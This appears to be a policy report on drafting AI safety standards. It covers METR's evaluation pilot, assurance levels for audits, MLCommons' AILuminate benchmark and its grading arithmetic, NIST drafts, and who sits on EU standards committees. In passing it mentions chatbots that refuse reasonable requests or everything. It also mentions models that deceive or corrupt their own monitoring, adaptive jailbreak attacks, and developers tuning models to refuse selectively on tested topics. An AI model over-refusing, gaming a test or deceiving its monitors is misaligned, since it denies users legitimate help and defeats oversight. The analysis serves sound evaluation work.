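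Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This is the strongest reason to worry about the November redactions. METR's conclusion may be right, but other evaluators can't learn how to reach it, and a standard needs a method that more than one organisation can follow.

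### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an outside assessment can prove. The levels combine the length of the audit, the depth of the auditor's access and how far the auditor relies on the company's word.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system; some internal information | Anything the company deliberately hides |
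| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways of cheating |

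Assurance levels describe how confident the auditor is in a finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A standard would therefore have to specify both the required assurance level and an acceptable result.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

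The Frontier Risk Report probably falls between the first two levels. METR assessed whole companies and had a wide range of non-public information, but the assessment lasted a month and much of the evidence came from the companies. METR's embedded team could reach AAL-2 if it stays for months and checks Anthropic's claims directly. It can't reach AAL-3 under the current terms, because that level requires white-box access to every model and Anthropic has kept the architecture off limits.

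Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to pilot AAL-3 methods, and later AAL-4 methods, with auditors, researchers and governments. Some of the obstacles are technical. For instance, an evaluator may not want the developer to see its test questions, while the developer doesn't want the evaluator to copy the model. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to try protected hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in real use. At AAL-4, auditors would also need ways to prove that no hidden training had taken place. Brundage and colleagues think such proof might one day support an agreement between the US and China.

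Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for it. The levels are still useful to people without that interest because they make it harder for a company to present three weeks of black-box testing as a full audit.

### Whether volunteers can test demanding criteria

A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". If so, pilots will produce only criteria that companies accept. METR's account of its own compromises supports this. The pressure comes less from money than from METR's dependence on the companies, which supply access and free use of their models and choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, as NDTV's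 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

METR defends the process by saying that it had "no established template" and gave METR more direct access and editorial independence than before. A pilot with harsher terms might have had no participants. Access has mostly grown since, from documents and interviews in 2025 to internal models in early 2026 and desks inside Anthropic that autumn.

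It is less clear that the pilots caused this growth. Between May and October 2026, AI agents hacked outside companies, Amodei called for a slowdown, and developers came under political pressure to accept inspection. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, and that OpenAI promised to embed evaluators too. Companies needed evaluators more than they had in February, so they probably offered better terms. The pilots still made a difference, because METR already had trained staff, working procedures and a record of keeping secrets when the companies wanted outside evaluators.

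The objection holds for some criteria but not others. Four competitors let an outsider examine their best internal models and publish findings they could not veto, which makes it much harder for any of them to call those terms impossible later. Drafters can reasonably treat the terms the companies accepted as a minimum, but they should not assume that terms the companies refused, or that METR never requested, are unworkable.

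A pilot that lets companies withdraw without being named can't show what happens when a company has to stay after seeing an unfavorable draft report. If the companies also control their own redactions, the pilot can't show whether they could cope with a regulator reading the full text. Testing either would require an obligation, such as the EU's duty on some developers to use outside evaluators, or a contract that companies sign before they know the results. METR could try such a contract in its next round by letting companies withdraw freely until testing begins and naming any that leave afterwards.

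## Records of standards written where none existed

METR had no template for its pilot, and MLCommons had none for a chatbot safety benchmark when it founded a working group at the end of 2023. The group published its choices in detail, so its papers show how people draft a standard without a template. However, the papers contain only the reasons the drafters chose to give, and may omit arguments that were rejected.

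MLCommons released version 0.5 of the benchmark in April 2024 and version 1.0, named AILuminate, in December 2024. Both versions define which chatbot replies are unacceptable, use prompts meant to provoke them, and grade the chatbot on the results.

### A deliberately incomplete first version

The MLCommons working group began with one situation, an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of hazard. The first version tested seven: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The group postponed the other six, including privacy, defamation and specialised advice, because it could not yet test them. It probably also found the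 first seven easier to agree on, since people disagree much more about what medical advice is acceptable than about whether a chatbot should help with murder.

The drafters had no standard to copy, so they drew on other sources. Over ten weeks they reviewed more than 25 existing lists of hazards and more than 50 sets of test data, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They took their definitions of "hazard" and "harm" from an engineering standard. To decide which activities count as crimes everywhere, they consulted a model criminal code for countries emerging from war. For the grades, they looked at film age ratings, crash-test star ratings and the traffic-light labels on food. They rejected stars, letters and medals because they thought people would misread them.

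The prompts drew on speech act theory, a branch of linguistics that classifies what people do when they say something. For example, a user can ask how to run an online scam, ask whether it is a good idea, or announce a plan to do it. The drafters identified 13 such types of interaction and wrote 32 sentence templates for them. Combining the templates with 725 short phrases produced 43,090 prompts, but these were less varied than that number suggests because they were based on only 725 ideas. About 63% of the prompts concerned hate, mainly because some templates repeated the same sentence for many social groups.

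Vidgen and colleagues told readers not to use version 0.5 to judge any system's safety. They withheld the names of the 13 models they tested and asked for comments on the choice of users, hazards, prompts, judging method and grades. All the models were openly available, so the group didn't need the developers' permission. Because the models were anonymous, the group could make mistakes in public without harming anyone's business. But a developer that isn't publicly named has little reason to look for errors in the test behind a bad grade, so the group may have missed comments from some of the most motivated critics.

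### What the first judge missed

Version 0.5 relied on one judge model, LlamaGuard, a safety filter built on Meta's Llama 2. LlamaGuard flagged 27,045 of 560,170 replies (4.8%) as unsafe. Three annotators then checked 660 flagged replies and 660 unflagged ones. By majority vote, they judged only 358 of the flagged replies unsafe, along with 88 of the unflagged ones. Vidgen and colleagues estimated from this that LlamaGuard classified about 86% of the full set correctly, and considered that good enough for a first version.

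If 13% of the unflagged replies were unsafe, the same error rates imply that about 15% of all replies were unsafe, three times the share LlamaGuard reported, and that LlamaGuard caught only about one in six of them. A judge that called every reply safe would have been right about 85% of the time. These figures are rough because the annotators' sample was not random, but they show that accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when most replies are safe. A standard should instead limit the share of unsafe replies that the judge misses.

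### From version 0.5 to version 1.0

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the second version. The group changed almost every part of the benchmark in eight months.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards tested | 7 of 13 | 12, after a merger of two categories |
| Prompts | 43,090, from 725 phrases and 32 templates | 24,000, from three suppliers |
| Imagined users | Typical, malicious or vulnerable | Malicious or vulnerable, some with basic tricks for getting round safeguards |
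| Access to prompts | All public | 12,000 hidden; 12,000 for practice, a tenth of them public |
| Judge | One open model | Several models, with their identity and method of combination secret |
| Overall grade | The worst grade for any hazard | Based on the share of all replies that break the rules |
| Results | 13 anonymous models | Named systems |

Hiding half the prompts is the change that MLCommons links most directly to feedback. During the drafting, MLCommons reported that version 0.5 had started a debate about openness, and compared full disclosure to giving students the exam questions in advance. The earlier paper had already predicted that later versions would not be fully open, so the feedback may have reinforced the decision more than prompted it.

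According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the drafters of version 0.5 of the benchmark noticed flaws that could give people a false sense of safety, and began a list of issues and fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers then lengthened the list while working on version 1.0. Ghosh and colleagues published it as an appendix, including fixes that MLCommons had not adopted. For example, MLCommons had compared the lengths of its prompts with those of real users' prompts, but had not published a fuller comparison with prompts collected from a chatbot in real use. The list also covers a weakness of hidden prompts, since testing a model on its developer's own servers sends the developer the prompts. Other drafters could easily copy this practice of publishing fixes they have not adopted, and a regulator would learn more from it than from a general section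 on limitations.

More than 50 organisations contributed to the benchmark, and Google, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm provided the initial funding for version 1.0. MLCommons picked the three prompt suppliers from more than 25 candidates. Anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. But the group never held a public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. People who could not attend regular meetings therefore had less chance to object than they would have with a draft from ISO or NIST. The guidelines for judging replies also follow American cultural norms, although a global team wrote them.

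Version 1.0 also dropped a useful part of the first version, 5,040 harmless prompts from a "typical" user. These could have shown whether a chatbot refuses reasonable requests, but the group lacked the resources to judge the refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would break none of version 1.0's rules. MLCommons forbids developers to train a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and can ban offenders permanently, but a test of over-refusal would be easier to enforce than a rule about how developers train their models.

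### How the grade works

The score S is the percentage of a system's replies that break the rules. To get the grade, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

The reference comes from "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system with the worse score breaks the rules on 240 of the 12,000 hidden prompts. The reference is then 2%.

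| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13–120 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 720 or more |

A chatbot with 312 violations has a score of 2.6%. Dividing by 2% gives 1.3, so it gets a "Good".

The overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Each of the 12 hazards has 1,000 hidden prompts. Suppose a chatbot has 150 violations in the weapons category and 10 in each of the other eleven. Its total of 260 gives a ratio of 1.08 and an overall grade of "Good". If the reference has 20 weapons violations, the chatbot's ratio in that category is 7.5, which is clearly "Poor". Under version 0.5, the worst category decided the overall grade, because the drafters didn't want to overstate a system's safety. Version 1.0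 still reports a grade for each hazard, but Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for non-technical people making yes-or-no decisions, who are the least likely to read the hazard grades.

Errors by the judge also affect the grade. After the experience with LlamaGuard, MLCommons designed the new set of judges to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, and as a result they reject many safe ones. This bias does not cancel out when one score is divided by another, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that it matters less than it seems to because the reference has the same bias. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also reject 1% of safe replies. A reference with a true score of 1% then appears to have 1.99%, and a chatbot with a true score of 4% appears to have 4.96%. The ratio falls from 4 to about 2.5, and a "Poor" chatbot becomes "Fair". At that error rate, "Excellent" is also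 almost unattainable, since even a perfectly safe chatbot would have about 120 apparent violations, ten times the limit.

Ghosh and colleagues report an error band for each score and acknowledge that the band can span several grades. A contract that requires a grade of "Good" should therefore specify what happens when the band also includes "Fair".

### A bar set by other models

The working group considered dozens of grading proposals for version 0.5. Fixed limits would have been the easiest to understand, but nobody had evidence for choosing the numbers. Ranking the systems would also have been simple, but a safe system could get a bad grade just because others were safer. Comparison with a reference shows what developers can already achieve and allows for some hazards being harder to avoid than others. The group used a reference for most grades and a fixed limit for the top one. This was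 a sensible choice for a first standard, because setting fixed limits for the other grades would have meant inventing thresholds and defending them to every developer that missed them.

The grading rule guarantees that at least two accessible systems get a "Good" or better, even if every chatbot on the market is dangerous. In the invented example, a "Good" chatbot breaks the rules on more than one in 40 prompts from malicious or vulnerable users. Whether that is acceptable depends on the hazard and on how many such users the chatbot has, and the comparison can't determine either of these.

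A chatbot's grade can also fall without any change to the chatbot. If better small models reduce the reference score from 2% to 1%, the chatbot with 312 violations drops from "Good" to "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and welcome the pressure this puts on developers. A changing reference would be awkward in a law, though, because a company could become noncompliant on the day a competitor released a safer model. Lawmakers could avoid this by naming a version of the benchmark and a date for switching to a newer one. MLCommons already requires developers to state which version they used and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

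MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives version 1.0 grades for 15 systems, all now old. None got "Excellent", four got "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Google's small Gemma 2 9b did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the benchmark's reference standard is not far too low or too high for large commercial models just because it comes from small ones. Mistral Large got "Fair" alone and "Good" with a filter on its output, which is a reason to grade the whole product and not just the model.

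Developers can keep their systems out of published results, but the publisher sometimes discloses the omission. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems that qualified for testing but do not appear in the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them. The systems came from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, which had helped to fund the benchmark. This is better than METR's rule that companies could leave its pilot without an announcement, since readers at least know which results are missing.

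Good grades also apply only to fairly unsophisticated users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models got "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested became less safe under deliberate attack. A fixed list of prompts can't measure resistance to an attacker who learns from each reply. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps by adapting them to the target model.

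### Later versions and the link to ISO

MLCommons has since regularly released incomplete first versions of its tests. It published its benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards) as a version 0.5 draft, covering open models without naming them. The Chinese-language test also began as a version 0.5 demonstration. The group had planned for four languages, but version 1.0 came out only in English. It added French in February 2025 (MLCommons, 2025), and Chinese and Hindi are still in development.

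In a pilot with images, some open models seemed safe only because they misunderstood the request, a problem similar to the one Canada's institute suspected with agents in Farsi. None of the automated judges the group tried could reproduce the human verdicts, so the judges need more work before a full version.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme with a risk label for non-specialists and a service that lets developers practise on private benchmarks before taking an official test. Its backers include KPMG, Qualcomm, and two companies whose models the benchmark grades, Google and Microsoft. A label would make the grading rule more influential, because buyers who see only the label won't know about the error band or the weak category behind it.

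MLCommons reports that two ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples. These citations don't oblige anyone to use the benchmarks. MLCommons is also helping to write a third standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which it describes as guidance on what makes a benchmark useful.

ISO's 42119-8 has a wider scope and covers how to assess the quality, including the safety, of systems that answer text prompts with text. It covers red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation. ISO lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. The document will be a Technical Specification, not yet a full standard. The published scope includes requirements and guidance but no mention of a pass mark.

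MLCommons has more practical experience of building a safety benchmark than most people who might draft the ISO criteria, but it also has an interest in criteria that its own benchmark, AILuminate, would meet. If the drafters published the fixes they rejected, as MLCommons did for AILuminate, outsiders could more easily check whether the criteria leave out the benchmark's known weaknesses.

### NIST's two zero drafts

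In the Zero Drafts project, NIST has no existing standard to work from, so it writes a first text itself. At the launch, it wanted contributions from people affected by AI as well as those who build it, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025). It looked for topics with an established body of scientific work and chose testing and documentation.

The testing outline came first, in July 2025. NIST made it easy to respond by accepting marked-up copies, bullet points or letters, and by inviting organisations to hold their own listening sessions. Written submissions become part of the public record, so outsiders can see what the Frontier Model Forum and others asked for, but they can't see the arguments made in MLCommons' weekly meetings.

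NIST set 12 September 2025 as the deadline for comments that would shape the first testing draft. On the same day, NIST (2025) issued an outline for the other topic, the documentation of datasets and models. In July 2026, NIST published the documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Although the testing outline had come out earlier, the documentation draft was the project's first to be released, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

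It is probably easier to agree on what a developer should write down than on how to test a model, which may explain the difference in pace, although with only two topics the reason might be staffing. The documentation text also became more specific between outline and draft. The outline concerned transparency among everyone involved with AI, while the draft's title refers to templates for documents that the public can read. Anyone can see whether a developer has filled in a template, but not whether the answers are true. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that it said might be the last before it submits the text to a standards body.

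The testing text doesn't prescribe methods, for good reasons. It has to suit a medical scanner as well as a chatbot, and a named test can become useless within months, as UK AISI's simulated network did. Each named method would also give members of the standards body another thing to oppose. But two laboratories could follow a framework that names no methods and still get scores more than six points apart, as the Singapore and US institutes did at first on GSM8K. A regulator could confirm that each had a documented process but couldn't use either score to enforce a limit.

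### General texts and checkable ones

Two other first standards, AEF-1 and STREAM, are easier to check because they cover very little. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. It requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on the findings, and a reader with access to the contract can check this without knowing anything about AI. STREAM applies only to reports on chemical and biological tests, and a reader can check a developer's report for omissions. Neither standard guarantees a good test, because an independent evaluator can still do poor work and a developer can fully report a weak test.

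The group that wrote a standard for AI bills of materials, which list the datasets, models and other components of a system, tried to cover more. It reports that its exhaustive early drafts met resistance. We would expect this even if every field were reasonable. Suppose each field is unacceptable to 2% of companies and the objections are independent. A draft with 50 fields would then give 64% of companies at least one reason to object (1 − 0.98^50), compared with 18% for a draft with 10 fields.

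Cutting fields is therefore an effective way to win support, but the fields that companies resist most may be the ones that would reveal most about safety, such as the source of the training data. Making a field optional keeps it in the text but lets the companies with the most to hide leave it blank. A better compromise is to require either an answer or a public reason for withholding it, so that a regulator can at least count the refusals.

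Drafters can also split the work between two documents. A formal standard, which takes years to change, could specify how to choose a test, how to check the judge and how to report uncertainty. A benchmark with a version number could then supply the prompts and the pass mark, and its owner could replace them when they no longer suit newer models. Drafters could pair ISO/IEC 42119-8 with AILuminate in this way. Because the benchmark's owner would then decide, in practice, which products pass, a standard that relies on a benchmark should also require a public comment period before the pass mark changes.

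## Interviews and membership counts on who takes part

A public comment period only helps people who have the time to read the draft. Outsiders have trouble telling who else shapes a standard, because standards bodies rarely publish who proposed or wrote a text. Researchers have therefore interviewed insiders and counted committee members.

### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi asked their 50 interviewees about one case: whether international standards can make language models fairer. Fairness is a relatively mature topic in AI policy, but language models have made it harder. If an older system shortlists job applicants, researchers can count its decisions for each group. A language model, by contrast, writes text on any subject, and a bias in the model can recur in every product other companies build on it.

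The interviewees were chosen for variety, not at random. Some write standards in formal bodies, some work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and some use standards in government or business. Seeking variety was sensible because people who write standards have an interest in there being more of them. But because the sample wasn't random, the share of interviewees who held a view is weak evidence of how common the view is.

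The interviewees described four problems. One was low adoption, partly because so many organisations now publish overlapping documents that potential users feel overwhelmed.

The ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But civil society, smaller companies and poorer countries were underrepresented because taking part requires so much time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that some well-paid experts spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

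The third problem was that standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, but fairness is partly a matter of values. One interviewee noted that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. A deployer and its tester applied this same 80% rule to a hiring tool in Singapore's pilot. An existing ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which is easier to agree on but doesn't settle which outcomes are fair.

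The last problem was the speed and complexity of the technology, which wider participation can make harder to handle. Some interviewees said that many participants couldn't attend consistently, so new members kept joining and reopening questions the committee had nearly agreed on.

### Whether faster groups should write the details

A standard that gives the dimensions and strength of a shipping container is enough to build and test one. Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI needs a further layer of detailed technical specifications, such as benchmarks, below the standard. Consortia and government AI institutes would write the specifications, while formal bodies would keep to higher-level rules.

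Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies, as happened with internet standards. But those were compatibility standards, whereas safety standards need outside pressure, which formal bodies can supply through their existing links with governments and certifiers. The second is for formal bodies to make more use of their fast-track procedures, some of which let an outside organisation submit its own text for approval. They object that these procedures are still too slow for AI and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result.

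The objection about scrutiny also applies to their own proposal. MLCommons, for instance, held no public comment period. Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal bodies and that such companies preferred the faster groups. Handing over the details to these groups would therefore give the companies more influence over the tests of their own models. The companies know the models best, so their influence might improve the tests technically, but someone else would have to check the pass marks.

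Drafters cannot easily keep value judgments in the formal standard and leave only technical details to the benchmark. If a standard required chatbots to avoid "unacceptable" replies but left the definition to a benchmark, the benchmark's developers would make the most contested decision.

The EU's experience so far fits the proposal fairly well. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the first harmonised standard to take effect under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Roberts and Ziosi think formal bodies do this kind of higher-level standard well. But this is only one standard, and they don't present their fairness case as representative of AI standards in general.

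### Counting a committee with no public list

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee for the AI Act's harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct it in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others described as members in posts or conference profiles.

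It found 143 people. Of these, 54 came from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups. People from companies and consultancies made up 55% of the total.

The group could not confirm every membership, and it missed many members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the total at more than 200. If the total was exactly 200, 57 members were missing, and the share from companies and consultancies was between 39% (if none of the 57 came from them) and 68% (if all did). Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions it.

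The group's figures for national committees are more reliable because they come from published lists. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half in France and the UK. Civil society supplied 4% of members in France and two of 89 in the UK.

In its January 2025 response, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had no official figures. About a year later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

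The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a consultant can count as either industry or independent. The table applies both methods to the 143 people in the LinkedIn count, treating the 29 others as outside industry.

| Consultants counted as | Industry | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Independent | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

If only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, industry would lose its majority. The full results are on a platform the public can't access, and the Commission's reply doesn't include the number of responses or a breakdown by group. Publishing both would resolve much of the disagreement without naming anyone.

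### What a headcount leaves out

An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow its work and at most five write the standards. With so few writers, a committee with a balanced membership could still produce a text written entirely by company representatives.

Headcounts don't determine votes either, because experts discuss the text in working groups but national delegations vote on it. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office, and insiders suspected that some companies paid consultants to represent them in other countries. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Seven people are only 5% of 143, but if each of them swayed a national position, they would influence nearly a third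 of the 22 European countries represented at JTC 21's plenary in November 2025.

That is an upper limit on what such a group could do. National committees decide their positions by consensus, and heads of delegation aren't allowed to depart from those positions. But they can still affect the discussion through what they emphasise and when they ask questions, and Microsoft employees regularly lead delegations for at least three countries.

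Whoever drafts an earlier text also influences the standards that follow it, because later participants have to argue against what it says. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the ISO/IEC texts, and six of those editors represented companies.

A headcount can also understate the influence of small groups. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were active in the debates and improving the protection of fundamental rights. They had good reason to think so, but they were judging their own work, and the criticism of the companies also came from an interested party, their opponents.

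### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions treat the public. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The European Commission replied that those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems. This is a good argument against adopting the rules in full, but not against publishing each expert's employer. The Commission also said that a draft is not part of EU law until the EU cites the finished standard, and that releasing working papers earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman's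 April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the EU's highest court had required public access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

On 25 November 2026, the inquiry found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

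The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. It does make the Commission's review more important, because outsiders who can't see who wrote a draft depend on the Commission to notice when it favours its authors. The Commission has some capacity to do this. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

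### Efforts to widen participation

EU law gives four organisations, representing smaller firms, consumers, the environment and workers, the right to take part in setting standards but not to vote. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for work on standards in all subjects, including AI, based on the averages in the European Commission's reply. The money helps them attend meetings, but unlike a multinational, they can't place experts in many national committees.

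JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads it and publishes a free newsletter on the committee's work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the task group presented its survey results and proposals for wider participation to the November plenary. The French standards body was preparing training for current and future members, which could shorten the 18 months that newcomers need.

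Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, without joining a national body. Commenting is much cheaper than attending meetings for years, but the enquiry comes after the working group has settled the structure and most of the compromises. Some civil society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that they would have no meaningful influence without full participation. They may be right about the structure of a draft, but a good comment can still change a definition or a threshold.

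In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the law would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to include smaller firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that national bodies would have to reduce what smaller firms pay to take part. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business groups welcome the aims but call for stronger representation of smaller firms.

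The proposal would also let the EU make more use of technical specifications from outside the recognised European bodies, much as Roberts and Ziosi recommend. Lawmakers should check that the participation duties apply to those specifications too. Otherwise, the most important decisions could move to groups without those duties.

### Benchmark developers without feedback

Benchmark developers would write many of these specifications. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built AI safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. The researchers found them through professional contacts and social media and spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026. Three researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the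 labels into themes.

The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other companies had adopted it. Even the two who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with clients lacked wider feedback. The developers who worked in industry evaluated their own companies' products with internal tests, red-team attacks, user logs and complaints rather than published benchmarks.

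Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark. That developer assumed that AI companies would soon train on any published prompts, so they gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. Another had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive because nobody reported using it. The other three hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

Five interviews are too few to show how common this is. Even if the five had been a random sample, one in five would be consistent with a true share from under 1% to about 72%, at 95% confidence. The sample came mainly from the researchers' own contacts. People may also describe their work flatteringly, but that makes the main finding more believable, since few developers would falsely say that nobody uses their work. MLCommons does keep updating its benchmark, but academic authors seldom have similar backers.

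The study shows a weakness in leaving the details to faster groups. A group that writes a test quickly may also abandon it quickly, and a formal standard that cites the test could then remain in force for years. Li and colleagues suggest that NIST or a similar organisation collect feedback on which benchmarks people use and pass it to the developers. Drafters could go further and cite only benchmarks that have a named maintainer and a review date.

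The interviews also suggest that what counts as balanced participation depends on how a benchmark treats disagreement among raters. The developer of the mental health benchmark held repeated training sessions because even psychiatrists disagreed about what was harmful. Another developer thought that a benchmark should record such disagreements instead of removing them. A few experts can settle the criteria once they agree, but if disagreements are recorded, the raters' communities matter a great deal. A standards committee would then have to decide whose judgement counts when a product needs a single verdict.

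### From seats to interests

A membership count shows who had access to the drafting. Interviews can show how people used that access, for example by coordinating across delegations. Neither shows whose interests the finished text serves, partly because the companies grouped under "industry" have different interests. A large AI company may want a European standard to match the international one it already follows. A small deployer may want a short checklist, and a testing firm gains from a longer one.

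A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, shows how misleading a count can be. According to an insider who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. They were well placed because a Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. But the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. It deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

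JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, after a dispute that delayed the start of the work by more than a year. An outsider looking only at the seats and editors would probably have predicted the opposite. The companies may still have won concessions within EN 18286, and some interviewees suspected that the delay suited them.

Finding out who influences a standard would require a record of each requested change, who asked for it and whether the drafters accepted it. JTC 21 must already have much of this, since according to ETUC it was completing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its risk management draft by December 2025. Acceptance rates alone would still mislead, because they count every change equally. A charity that gets one safety requirement accepted has changed the standard more than a company that gets 90 spelling corrections accepted.

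## What changed between drafts after industry objected

Nobody has published a record of who asked for each change to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. But the drafts and some of the companies' objections are public, so outsiders can compare what companies requested with what they got. The safety and security chapter is the most useful to compare because it contains the disputed duty to let outside evaluators test a model.

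That chapter applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July. The drafters received 427 submissions before they started, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

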